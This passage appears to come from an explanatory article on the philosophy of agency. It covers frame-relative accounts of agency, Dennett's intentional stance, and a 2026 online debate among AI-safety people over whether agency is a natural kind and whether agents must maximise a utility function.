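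Abel and colleagues say their argument is purely philosophical, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof. They seem right that we can't answer the question without making these choices. They also claim that the choices are arbitrary, which is less clear. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another, and nobody has supplied such rules for agency. Observers can also have good reasons for choosing a frame. For example, a biologist can treat a bacterium's membrane as its boundary because the cell builds and repairs it.

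They also suggest using the intentional stance to choose between frames, by preferring the one with more predictive or explanatory power. By that standard, it would be better to treat the lectern as a piece of furniture than as something with a goal.

### Whether agency is a natural kind

A *natural kind* is a category that reflects how the world is divided, independently of what interests us. Gold is a standard example, and weeds are a standard counterexample because a weed is just a plant that someone doesn't want. In 2026, people interested in AI safety disagreed online about whether agents are a natural kind.

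The person who started the discussion argued that agency is a useful construct and not a natural kind. They drew on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that facts about whether someone is the same person over time are really facts about other things, such as how their memories are connected. Similarly, facts about agency would really be facts about how a system maintains its boundary, processes information and chooses what to do. If we treat agents as a fundamental kind, we may start to think that a *true* agent maximises a utility function and that people and animals are imperfect versions of one.

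The argument also gave an example of someone who could sensibly lack a single utility function. A person might prefer being a good lawyer to a bad one, and a good writer to a bad one, without preferring either career to the other or considering the two equally good. Such a person can refuse any trade that isn't a clear improvement on what they already have. This prevents others from exploiting them through a series of trades that leaves them worse off, which is the usual warning about such preferences.

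One critic asked which notion of a natural kind the argument used. On a view associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a category is natural enough if it is useful in our best science. By that standard, agency may qualify as well as many other biological categories do. A stricter standard that excluded agency might exclude those categories too. The critic also thought that utility functions belong to the theory of rationality, so showing their limits tells us little about agency. The original writer largely accepted this, but thought people often assume that agents will inevitably become more rational. The writer also conceded that "natural kind" may not itself be a natural kind, since our interests affect which boundaries seem clear to us.

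Another participant argued that evolution makes agency a fairly natural concept, at least for organisms that can sense and move, but agreed that the utility maximiser is a drastic simplification. A utility function that captured everything an animal does would be at least as complicated as its genome. If so, a short goal such as "leaves many copies of its genes" can only be an approximation, but Dennett's test requires no more than that.

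Describing something by a goal can be useful even when it clearly isn't an agent. In a story the original writer gave as an example, the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the wartime atomic bomb project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them, because otherwise they grew careless. The advice may well have kept people safe, but the uranium fails Dennett's test because physics already predicts when it will start a chain reaction.
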